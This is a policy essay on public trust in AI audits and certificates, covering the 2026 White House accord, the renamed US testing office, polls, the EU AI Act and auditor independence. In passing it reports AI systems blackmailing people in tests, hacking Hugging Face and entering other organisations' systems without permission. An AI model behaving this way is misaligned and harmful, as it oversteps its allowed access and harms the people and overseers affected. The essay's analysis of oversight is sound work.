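*Safety Nudges* (2026) found that warnings shown during chatbot conversations made people more careful with individual answers but barely changed their overall trust in chatbots. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that trust in AI advice averaged 3.94 out of 5 and stayed high whichever disclaimer people saw. Naming a specific fault may lower trust more than a general caution does, since the warnings about chatbots that tend to agree with their users did lower it a little.

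People may also overestimate how much candour raises their trust. Participants interviewed for *From keywords to semantics* (2025) thought a system would seem more trustworthy if its makers were upfront about its limits. None of the experiments above found such a gain in trust, though none tested a developer's own admission of limits.

### The penalty for looking

Developers can alarm the public by admitting a model's faults, or look as if they are advertising by admitting none. Staying silent about faults may still be safer commercially. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that any given model would blackmail someone in a test like Anthropic's. One developer reports that its model did, so the reader becomes sure about that model. A rival's card reports no such failure. If only one in ten developers would run the test and publish a bad result, the rival's card should lower the reader's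 estimate for its model only from 50% to 47%. If half of developers would, the estimate should fall to 33%.

In either case the rival's model looks safer, even if the rival never ran the test. A reader who doesn't check whether it did will be more reassured than the figures justify. Requiring every developer to run the same tests and publish the results would remove this unfair comparison, because a model with no reported failure would then have passed.

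Vaccine research suggests how the public might respond to each choice, but applying it to AI companies is an inference. If people react as they did in Petersen and colleagues' study, a candid developer would lose some users now but be more believable later, although a company selling a product may get less credit for candor than a health agency. In Betsch and Sachse's work, a drug company's firm denials had poor results, which suggests that a card listing no faults may also do poorly. If stories of AI failures put people off as individual vaccine injury reports did, a developer would do better to publish how often a model misbehaved, and under what conditions, than to rely on a single story.

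OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra in its public safety overview as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it warned that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". The warning is more informative, but far fewer people are likely to read it.

Readers also have little recourse if a card is wrong. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares AI disclosure with American nutrition labels. Food companies write those labels themselves, and consumers cannot sue under federal law to enforce them. The paper concludes that transparency is useful only as far as someone can audit and enforce it.

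## The United States turns to outside auditors for AI

A system card gives more assurance when someone outside the company has checked it. In the United States, a small federal office, which has had three names under two presidents, first did this checking. In September 2026, President Donald Trump and the heads of six companies agreed that the companies would hire their own auditors instead.

### A testing office with three names

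President Joe Biden's administration set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that develops measurement standards. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's testing guidelines. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. The institute could not block a release, so its influence depended on the companies' cooperation and on whether people believed its findings.

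Many Republicans already saw Biden's AI policy as partisan. The party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal his executive order on AI, which it said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The following month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had sent the institute's research partners a new agreement that dropped the terms "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" and required partners to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". A company might put any of those terms on a seal, but to these officials they seem to have taken on the kind of political meaning that "Protect the Environment" had for some buyers of light bulbs.

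Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the office the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, complaining that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The new name dropped the word "safety", but the centre kept the job of testing models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

In April 2026, the administration hired a director for the centre and fired them within days, according to ABC News. The replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has filled in since. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why. By October it had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).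 "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, and on 29 September he ordered federal agencies to adopt it.

In October the White House also became more involved in the centre's work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would start reporting to two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the change to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former government officials told the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried, that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report to the White House informally.

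Critics of the move fear that the White House could alter or mute unwelcome findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others argue that working near the president gives a tiny office more prominence and perhaps more money. Both may be right, since the move could make the office more powerful but its findings less believable. Democrats trusted the same EPA safety finding less when it carried Trump's name instead of Biden's, and a CAISSI finding would now be hard to separate from the president.

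The end of publication is probably more damaging than the reporting line, because an office that publishes nothing, however honest its staff, cannot build a record of unfavourable findings that might win over sceptics.

### "Woke AI" and the case against Anthropic

The Trump administration also wanted assurance about AI models, but against a different standard. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan*, released on 23 July, included a section on making sure that advanced AI protects free speech and American values. The same day, Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order requiring the language models that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that developers must not favour.

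The complaint behind the order had some basis. The order cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including Vikings and the Pope, and Google had paused its Gemini image generator in 2024 over similar errors. Opponents, including the Democratic senator Edward Markey, objected that a government takes a side when it decides which answers are neutral. One provision softens the order by letting vendors meet the demand for openness about ideological judgements by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions or test results.

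A certificate of neutrality under this order would therefore be based on much the same paperwork as a certificate of safety. It would probably reassure many Republicans and make some Democrats suspicious, while a seal for "responsible AI" might do the opposite, though nobody appears to have tested either effect.

Anthropic has faced the most prominent accusations of partisanship among the AI companies. In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused it of "fear-mongering" in pursuit of *regulatory capture*, which means shaping rules to protect established companies from smaller rivals, and of trying to bring in "woke AI" through laws in Democratic states. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported much of the administration's AI policy and worked with the federal government. He pointed out that the California law it backed exempted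 companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, which is hard to reconcile with a plan to hurt start-ups. He wrote that managing AI's effects on society should be a matter of "policy over politics".

Critics who saw the government's safety testers, AI companies and independent testers as one camp could point to people who had moved between them. Elizabeth Kelly, the AI Safety Institute's first director, joined Anthropic after leaving the government. Paul Christiano, the institute's head of AI safety, had founded the research organisation that the independent tester METR grew out of.

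These links are good reason to ask about impartiality, but they are weak evidence of party affiliation. Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of those who do have worked for the companies that build the models or for groups that worry about them. An agency that turned all these people away would struggle to test anything. It could instead publish its methods and results so that people with other views could check them for bias.

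### What the companies signed

Several AI incidents made outside checks more urgent in the summer of 2026. In July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed a testing incident of its own. Also in July, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator. By mid-September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

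The two-page agreement that followed, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, leaves testing to each company and the auditor it hires. Its commitments are also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump signed it at the White House on 29 September with Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control.

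| Layer | Who is responsible | What they are to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The company, through internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways |
| 2 | An internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal |
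| 3 | An independent external auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls are working |
| 4 | An independent committee of the board of directors | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure the company fixes what they find |

The third layer is a third-party audit of the company's controls, not directly of its models. An auditor might truthfully report that a company reliably detects dangerous behaviour, even though its newest model behaves dangerously quite often. A headline that shortened this to "auditors pass new AI model" would mislead readers, much as the Swiss trust label could mislead people who assumed it covered accuracy.

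The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies "have to self-police" (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). He expected them to comply because, he said, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake", and he thought they would end up policing each other (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). The signatories also wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations.

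Fear for its reputation gives a company a real incentive, but that incentive existed before the summer's incidents too. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the Hugging Face hack. An internal team and a board committee might have brought such warnings to people with the power to act. Both would still work for the company that had ignored the warnings, so much depends on the outside auditor.

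Trump cast some doubt on whether an outsider could do the job, saying it was very hard for someone to come in and examine the models because they are so complex. He expected the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to deal with people who misused them. Amodei said after the meeting that the technology had "very real risks" and that how to address them was "still under discussion". Zuckerberg described the accord as a start.

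Outside reaction did not divide neatly by party. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, described the accord as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though it left other questions open. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with room to innovate. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm to Americans.

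People who think Trump favours fast AI development could take his support for outside audits more seriously because it goes against his usual position. But on the same day, he promised to "never stifle" the technology's growth and praised the companies for policing themselves, so listeners who expected him to protect the industry could easily see the accord as another way of doing so.

### From promises to deadlines

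Trump had suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee the whole enterprise. On 4 October he instead announced a "Super Intelligence Force", chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Trump also made Clayton his AI czar, the official who coordinates federal AI policy. The force's members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

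The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, reports that it has 120 days to finish, which would be mid-February 2027 if the count began that day. The task force asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and control of the models and accountability for them. As of early November, the administration had not explained how it would monitor whether the companies kept their promises.

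Dates came on 3 December, after officials from the force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do.

| By | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a dated plan for its technical safety controls |
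| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

The commitments remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no set date to finish their work. As of 6 December, no company appeared to have announced its auditor under the accord, and no auditor's report had been published.

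The first public news will therefore be that the companies have hired auditors, which is almost no evidence about whether their models are safe. All six have promised to hire one regardless, so the announcement is about equally likely whether a company's models are safe or not. The public would learn more if a company missed the deadline.

### Who counts as an independent auditor

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out a gap in the third layer. The accord does not define who may audit, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, and would profit from rules that favour accredited assessors, but the accord does leave these questions open.

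In one of Desai's examples, a firm helps design a company's safety controls and then audits them. The company does not control the firm, but the firm is judging its own work. In another, an auditor agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers mistake for approval of the whole system. Desai wants auditors to disclose commercial ties before they start, explain their methods, submit to independent quality review and state what they left out. She also argues that technical evaluators and assurance professionals need each other, because evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals know how to examine a company's governance and evidence.

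Desai describes an existing joint offering from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents. It combines SOC 2, an established examination of how a company protects its systems and customers' data, with quarterly technical tests of agents. A company could use something similar to keep its promise under the accord, or it could choose a far lighter review.

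Letting companies choose their auditors also allows what accountants call *opinion shopping*, in which a company consults several auditors and uses the one with the most favourable view. Suppose that every auditor is honest and passes 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. A single pass then has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises the probability that a system is safe from 50% to 90%. If a company may instead try up to three auditors, whose mistakes are independent, and announce only the first pass, 99.9% of safe systems and 27.1% of unsafe ones will get a pass. The likelihood ratio drops to about 3.7, and the probability rises from 50% to only 79%.

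A reader who knows what the company did should discount the result, even though none of the auditors in this example is biased. Companies could remove the doubt by naming the auditor before the work starts and publishing the outcome whatever it is. As Mascellino describes the accord, the auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and none of the four layers includes a promise to publish those reports.

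### What Americans told pollsters

Quinnipiac University surveyed 1,202 adults from 24 to 27 September and released the results the day after the accord was signed. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) reports that 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies. A large majority favoured requiring companies to meet independent safety benchmarks, even if that slowed development. Guardrails were very or somewhat important to 91%, and 81% put safety ahead of innovation. However, 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China, and respondents did not have to choose between that and safety.

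The accord offers a kind of independent check, but it lets companies choose their own auditors, and three-quarters of Americans distrust those companies' leaders. That distrust could extend to the auditors. The poll doesn't show whether it does, because it covered only the leaders.

Support for government testing goes back at least to the summer. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*, reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and a government-designed test that would hold developers accountable. Voters in either party can like that idea without trusting the current administration, since they can imagine the agency under a president of their choice.

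Two September polls allow a closer comparison of the parties. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The other poll surveyed 1,007 likely voters through web panels on 15 and 16 September. Its one-page summary, *Trump and AI* (2026), gives the exact questions and weighting method but does not name the pollster, so its figures deserve more caution.

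| Share who agree | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety is the higher priority in AI (*Trump and AI*) | 76% | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Disapprove of Trump's handling of AI policy (*Trump and AI*) | 52% | 86% | 18% | 50% |
| Trump puts innovation ahead of safety (*Trump and AI*) | 55% | 63% | 42% | 60% |
| AI is developing too fast (Labow) | 64% | 76% | 54% | not given |

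The parties were 7 points apart on the question about safety, 22 points apart on the speed of AI development, and 68 points apart on Trump. If each party made up about a third of the sample, chance alone could account for nearly all of the 7-point gap but almost none of the 68-point gap.

In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI and 42% were not sure. Only 10% of Democrats were not sure about his handling of AI. Trump's backing for an auditor might therefore sway undecided Republicans, while most Democrats have already judged his AI policy.

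Across all respondents, 19% approved of Trump's handling of AI in this poll, compared with 31% in AP-NORC's. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that opinion changed within two weeks, because the polls surveyed different populations and 29% chose "not sure" in this one.

The opposition is not much more trusted on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democratic Party more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republican Party more, and 39% said neither could do a good job. An auditor endorsed by both parties might avoid looking partisan but gain little from either endorsement.

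Opinions on AI may also be less settled than the large majorities suggest. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had opposed. Voters in both parties thought the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future, and half said AI was moving too fast. But AI ranked last of 13 issues they cared about. The sponsor had an interest in the first result, so the low ranking is more credible than the rest. Voters who seldom think about AI may be easy to sway for or against a certified product.

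### The question the polls left out

These polls show that the idea of testing AI appeals to both parties, but not how people would react to a certificate from a particular body with a political reputation. The September polls were finished before the companies signed the accord, so they could not measure reactions to it. In November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) covered the trustworthiness of AI companies' leaders, so it was again about the developers and not the people who check them.

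Someone can support independent testing and still distrust every available tester. Two hypothetical voters might both want safety tests and both think a new model is 50% likely to be safe. One, a Democrat, believes that CAISSI, under this White House, would pass 90% of safe models and 70% of unsafe ones, so a pass would raise that voter's estimate only to 56%. The other, a Republican, trusts CAISSI to pass 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones, so the estimate would rise to 82%. If METR issued the certificate instead, their estimates might be reversed. A poll that asked only about support for testing would get the same answer from both.

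The 86% disapproval among Democrats also doesn't show that a certificate linked to the White House would drive them away. Someone who disapproves of Trump's policy because it requires too little of companies might welcome an audit as better than nothing. Many people who distrusted fact-checkers still believed labelled headlines less, and the same could happen with auditors. Pollsters would have to ask people about a certified model directly to learn whether the certificate counts against it.

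A pollster could test whether the auditor's name affects how safe people think a model is by telling everyone about the same audit result and randomly changing the name, for example between CAISI, METR, an accounting firm and a university. If answers split about evenly, the survey would need about 700 people from each party for each name. That would give it a good chance of detecting a 7.5-point difference, the size of the gap between the Trump and Biden versions of the EPA finding. With four names, a control group that read no audit result, and two parties, that comes to about 7,000 people, far more than the standard sample of about 1,000. If the companies announce their auditors by the end of December, the survey could use the real names.

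## Whether governance by audit needs the public to believe the auditor

Six companies have promised audits to the White House. At each company, a board committee, rather than the voters whom pollsters ask about AI, will read the audits first. How much public distrust weakens governance by audit therefore depends on who acts on a certificate, and a certificate can change behaviour in at least six ways.

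| Route | Who acts on the certificate | How public distrust could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Legal permission to sell | Regulators | Voters elect a government that changes the law |
| Government purchasing | Officials who buy for agencies | A new government changes what they must ask for |
| Insurance and liability | Insurers and courts | Jurors doubt the auditor |
| Business customers | Purchasing departments | Their own customers complain |
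| Consumer choice | Shoppers | Shoppers ignore the seal or avoid the product |
| Political support | Voters | Voters stop backing the scheme |

Purchasing officials follow their rules whatever the public thinks of a certifier. But elections can change those rules. Trump's 2025 order, for example, required agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models.

Business customers can make a voluntary certificate almost compulsory. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) describes how SOC 2, the data-security examination, spread without any law once large companies began to demand it from their suppliers. Most consumers have probably never heard of SOC 2, so their trust can hardly have mattered.

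An insurer that bases its premiums on an auditor's reports loses money if the auditor passes unsafe systems, so it has a reason to check the auditor's record. Courts are less insulated from public opinion. A company being sued might offer a certificate as evidence of care, and jurors would bring their own opinions of the certifier. *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (2024), from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, raises the possibility that lawmakers could give certified systems a *safe harbour*, a legal protection from some claims. A court would then mainly need to establish that the certificate was valid.

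Only shoppers and voters act directly on their own opinion of the auditor. Almost all experiments on endorsements and labels studied members of the public, so their results apply mainly to what people buy and how they vote.

### A mark that the law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives a certificate legal force. It bans some uses of AI and sets strict rules for "high-risk" ones. The European Commission's guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists high-risk examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan, and safety components in robot-assisted surgery.

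Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show through a *conformity assessment* that the system meets requirements in areas such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The provider then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and phone chargers in Europe. National authorities can later inspect the system, order the provider to withdraw it and impose fines.

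Providers of most high-risk software that is not part of another product assess it themselves. Outside examiners, called *notified bodies*, assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need an outside examination, such as many medical devices. A CE mark on a program that sorts job applications will usually be what ISO calls a first-party declaration, not a certification. A job applicant who assumes that an independent auditor has tested the program will usually be wrong.

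The dates below come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on notified bodies and on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, with enforcement |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans, including one on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent |
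| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the last two dates. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. No high-risk system therefore needs a CE mark under the AI Act until December 2027.

The delay happened mainly because technical standards were late, and had little to do with distrust of assessors. The Act relies on these *harmonised standards* to tell companies how to comply. Authorities presume that a company following them meets the matching legal requirements (a *presumption of conformity*). The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first one, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still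 writing the rest. The new dates give them time to finish, according to the law blog Data Protection Report (2026).

Once the rules apply, a company will need the mark to sell its software even if job applicants distrust the mark. The Commission also hopes to win public trust, and its guide says the Act "ensures that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". The mark could keep dangerous products off the market without winning that trust.

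### A seal that buyers can ignore

The Digital Trust Label, the seal in Scharowski and colleagues' survey, is voluntary, so a company selling a digital service in Switzerland will pay for the audit only if it expects the label to bring in enough business. Suppose an audit costs €30,000 and each extra sale brings in €50. If 20,000 shoppers see the seal and 4% of them buy because of it, the company gains €40,000, which covers the audit. If half of the shoppers distrust the issuer and ignore the seal, the gain falls to €20,000 and the company does without the audit.

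Distrust can reduce safety even when it drives no shoppers away. A company that expects no marketing benefit from a seal may skip the voluntary audit, and then it never learns about the faults an auditor would have found. If the seal also repelled some shoppers, even fewer companies would apply. The EU's rules require companies to do the work even if they expect no marketing benefit.

### How distrust could bring a scheme down

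One argument that public trust matters is that legal requirements can be repealed. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, for example. The federal testing office survived, but with a new mission and less public output.

Europe shows that an audit scheme can lose momentum without losing trust. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, legal scholar Raposo (2026) complains that the AI Act overregulates and that the Omnibus only gave Brussels more time. Such a critic could fully trust the examiners and still want a lighter law. Costs and missing paperwork may threaten an audit scheme more than public suspicion does.

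Another argument, that distrust may lead people to shun safe products, has weaker evidence. Confidence in established vaccines held up when trust in the CDC fell, and Democrats who read about the EPA's finding under Trump opposed the spraying more but didn't value orange juice any less. Distrust of a certifier may therefore affect a company through politics sooner than through sales.

Audits can also become partisan. American election officials often recount a sample of ballots after a vote to check the original count. *Audits of the 2020 American election show an accurate vote count* (Baltz, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) collects the results for that year and finds that the original count was accurate. Yet in a survey of 2,000 Americans, only 13% of Republicans thought that fewer than 1% of ballots are miscounted on average, and most put the figure above 5% (Jaffe, Loffredo and colleagues,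 2023, *What Effect do Audits Have on Voter Confidence?*).

Some of those Republicans may never have heard the audit results, since about half of all respondents did not know how many states carry out audits. The audits could confirm who had won whether or not the public believed them. But an election is also supposed to persuade the losers to accept the result, so an audit that persuades only the winners has done only part of its job. Few AI certificates have to do this. A certificate for a program that sorts job applications, for example, does not need to convince a defeated rival that the program works.

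Distrust can also create demand for audits. Jaffe and colleagues note that a record number of states required election audits in 2020, and that both people who believed that year's result and people who denied it had reasons to want them. Similarly, distrust of AI companies is probably one reason Americans want outsiders to test AI. That distrust becomes a problem for governance by audit when it spreads to the outside testers.

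### A regulator as the audience

The best evidence that audits can work without a trusting public comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, a court order has required heavily polluting plants there to hire private auditors, who measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment on 473 of these plants.

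Under the old system, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who cheated. But regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Auditors often charged less than it cost to take the measurements, so some had probably not taken them.

The researchers randomly chose half of the plants in each region for a new system that assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. An independent agency repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning the plant. In the second year, auditors who reported more accurately earned more.

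To check audits under the old system, the researchers had the same agency recheck some plants that still used it. Auditors had wrongly reported pollution as within the legal limit in 29% of cases. The new system reduced these false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring better people.

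The plants then cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which faced the heaviest penalties, cut it most. Duflo and colleagues think the plants realised that the regulator would now receive reliable reports, an explanation that doesn't require the people living downstream to believe the auditors.

The Gujarat regulator did have to believe the auditors. Under the old system, it considered their reports useless for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. The regulator's distrust was justified, and it had undermined the scheme. The scheme also had a court's backing, which protected it from public opinion and from an industry lawsuit to end it.

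The White House accord has no such regulator, so it depends more on public trust than schemes with more legal powers do. Public opinion is one of the few outside pressures on the companies, and it can work only if people learn what the auditors found and believe it.

### When people believe a bad certificate

A trusted certificate does the most harm when it is wrong. In Gujarat, 29% of all the rechecked readings were false passes. Some of those readings were not passes, so anyone who trusted a pass would have been wrong about that plant's pollution more than 29% of the time.

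The harms of too much and too little trust are easiest to compare with invented figures. Suppose 1,000 AI systems are audited and half are unsafe. An honest auditor passes 90% of the safe ones and 10% of the unsafe ones, while a captured auditor passes every system. Trusting buyers use every system that passes. Distrustful buyers use only systems with a certificate they believe.

| | Honest auditor | Captured auditor |
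|---|---|---|
| Trusting buyers | Use 450 safe and 50 unsafe systems | Use 500 safe and 500 unsafe systems |
| Distrustful buyers | Use none and miss 450 safe systems | Use none and avoid 500 unsafe systems |

A campaign to raise trust in auditors could help people whose auditor is independent, but if the auditor is captured, every buyer the campaign persuades is worse protected than before. Improving the auditor first avoids this danger, but trust may not follow, since few buyers can tell a captured auditor from an independent one.

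A false pass can also weaken other protections. A city that believes its emergency-call system is safe may see no reason to keep enough human staff to take over if it fails. Even an accurate certificate may make people slightly less vigilant, as in the experiment on bacterial infestation. Certifiers should therefore state what users still need to check.

### Changing who pays the auditor

In Gujarat, plants had chosen and paid their own auditors, and the experiment ended both practices. It introduced a central pool, random assignment, surprise checks and higher pay together, so nobody can tell how much each contributed to the improvement. Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that the second year's bonuses for accuracy helped on their own. They also warn that other industries may respond differently.

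A similar system for AI could charge each developer a fee and let a regulator or another outside body assign the auditors. Companies could then no longer choose auditors they expect to be favourable. This should also be easier to explain to sceptics, although the Gujarat experiment measured the honesty of the reports, not public trust in them.

Auditors may also depend on AI companies because many specialists in advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends barring lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit and requiring anyone else on the team to disclose theirs.

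An auditor may also depend on a company's technology. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading three kinds of independence from 0 to 3 in audits of AI *agents*, systems that act with little supervision.

- Who controls the auditor. A separate organisation that the company pays, the usual arrangement for audits of algorithms today, falls one step short of the top grade. The top grade goes to an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access.
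- Whether the auditor uses the same technology, such as the same AI model, as the system it checks.
- Whether the company could have altered the evidence, such as the system's activity logs.

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An audit would get a poor grade if it relied on logs the company could edit, even if a government appointed and paid the auditor.

The second kind of independence matters because auditors increasingly use AI themselves, and two copies of a model tend to miss the same things. If the system and its AI auditor each miss a share *p* of faults, the share that both miss is

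p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If each misses 20% of faults and the misses are unrelated, both miss only 4%. With a correlation of 0.5 they both miss 12%. With a correlation of 1 they both miss 20%, and the audit has added nothing.

Hiring more auditors of the same kind does not solve the problem. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey statistics, in which *n* auditors whose misses have a correlation of ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand to just under two. A developer could truthfully announce that ten AI auditors had passed its product, and most listeners would greatly overestimate the assurance this provides.

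In one model, an ordinary internal audit of an agent catches only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle find. That figure depends on assumed values, so it illustrates the danger without measuring it. A buyer can often find out who paid an auditor, but seldom which AI model the auditor used or who kept the logs. Public suspicion may therefore focus on money and overlook weaknesses that are just as serious.

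### Approval that nobody expected

A sceptic might believe an auditor who did not want to approve the product. Chiang and Knight's *Media Bias and Influence* is the best test of this idea with real endorsements. They used daily surveys taken before the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections to compare each newspaper's readers before and after it endorsed a candidate. They used each newspaper's ownership and its readers' preferences to estimate how likely it was to endorse the Democrat.

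*The New York Times* had an estimated 90% chance of endorsing the Democrat in 2000, and its endorsement of Al Gore changed the minds of less than 1% of its readers. *The Denver Post* and the *Chicago Sun-Times* made more surprising endorsements, and each persuaded about 3% of its readers. Readers seem to have allowed almost completely for a paper's bias.

The result held up in most of the researchers' checks, but it lost statistical significance when they estimated a paper's leaning from everyone in its area instead of from its readers. *The Influence of Biased Local Newspaper Endorsements* (2023), a later analysis of county results in elections for governor and the Senate, also found that credible endorsements had a modest effect, about 1.3 percentage points. Surprise makes an endorsement more persuasive, but 3% of readers is still a small share.

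The same reasoning limits what a lenient auditor can achieve. If listeners follow the updating rule, the possible changes in their belief must balance:

P(pass) × rise after a pass = P(refusal) × fall after a refusal

If a listener expects an auditor to pass 90% of systems, a pass can raise their confidence by only one-ninth as much as a refusal would lower it. Someone who starts at 50% confidence can lose at most 50 points from a refusal, so a pass can raise their confidence by at most 5.6 points, to about 56%. For approvals to raise confidence much, the auditor has to be willing to refuse systems, and listeners have to know that.

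Auditors from opposed camps could persuade both sides. Of the two hypothetical voters, one trusts CAISSI more and the other trusts METR more, so a pass from either body alone leaves one voter at 56% and the other at 82%. If both bodies pass the model and their mistakes are unrelated, the likelihood ratios multiply to 1.29 × 4.5 = 5.8 for both voters, and both reach 85%.

The calculation fails if both bodies rely on the same tests or AI tools, since they would make the same mistakes. It also assumes that each voter accepts the other side's auditor as slightly informative. Nobody appears to have tested a joint certificate for an AI system. The closest evidence is the experiment on "Blue" and "Red" fact-checkers, whose warnings worked in both camps.

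An outside auditor who belongs to only one camp may not help. Jaffe and colleagues asked people which of two counties had the more reliable election result, and varied who had audited each county. Overall, people had more confidence when an outside contractor did the audit than when state or local officials did. But Republicans and independents strongly preferred contractors, while Democrats trusted them less. The researchers attribute this split to Arizona and Wisconsin, where Republican politicians hired outsiders to review the 2020 vote, which led people to associate "independent" audits with a party.

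### Publishing the bad results

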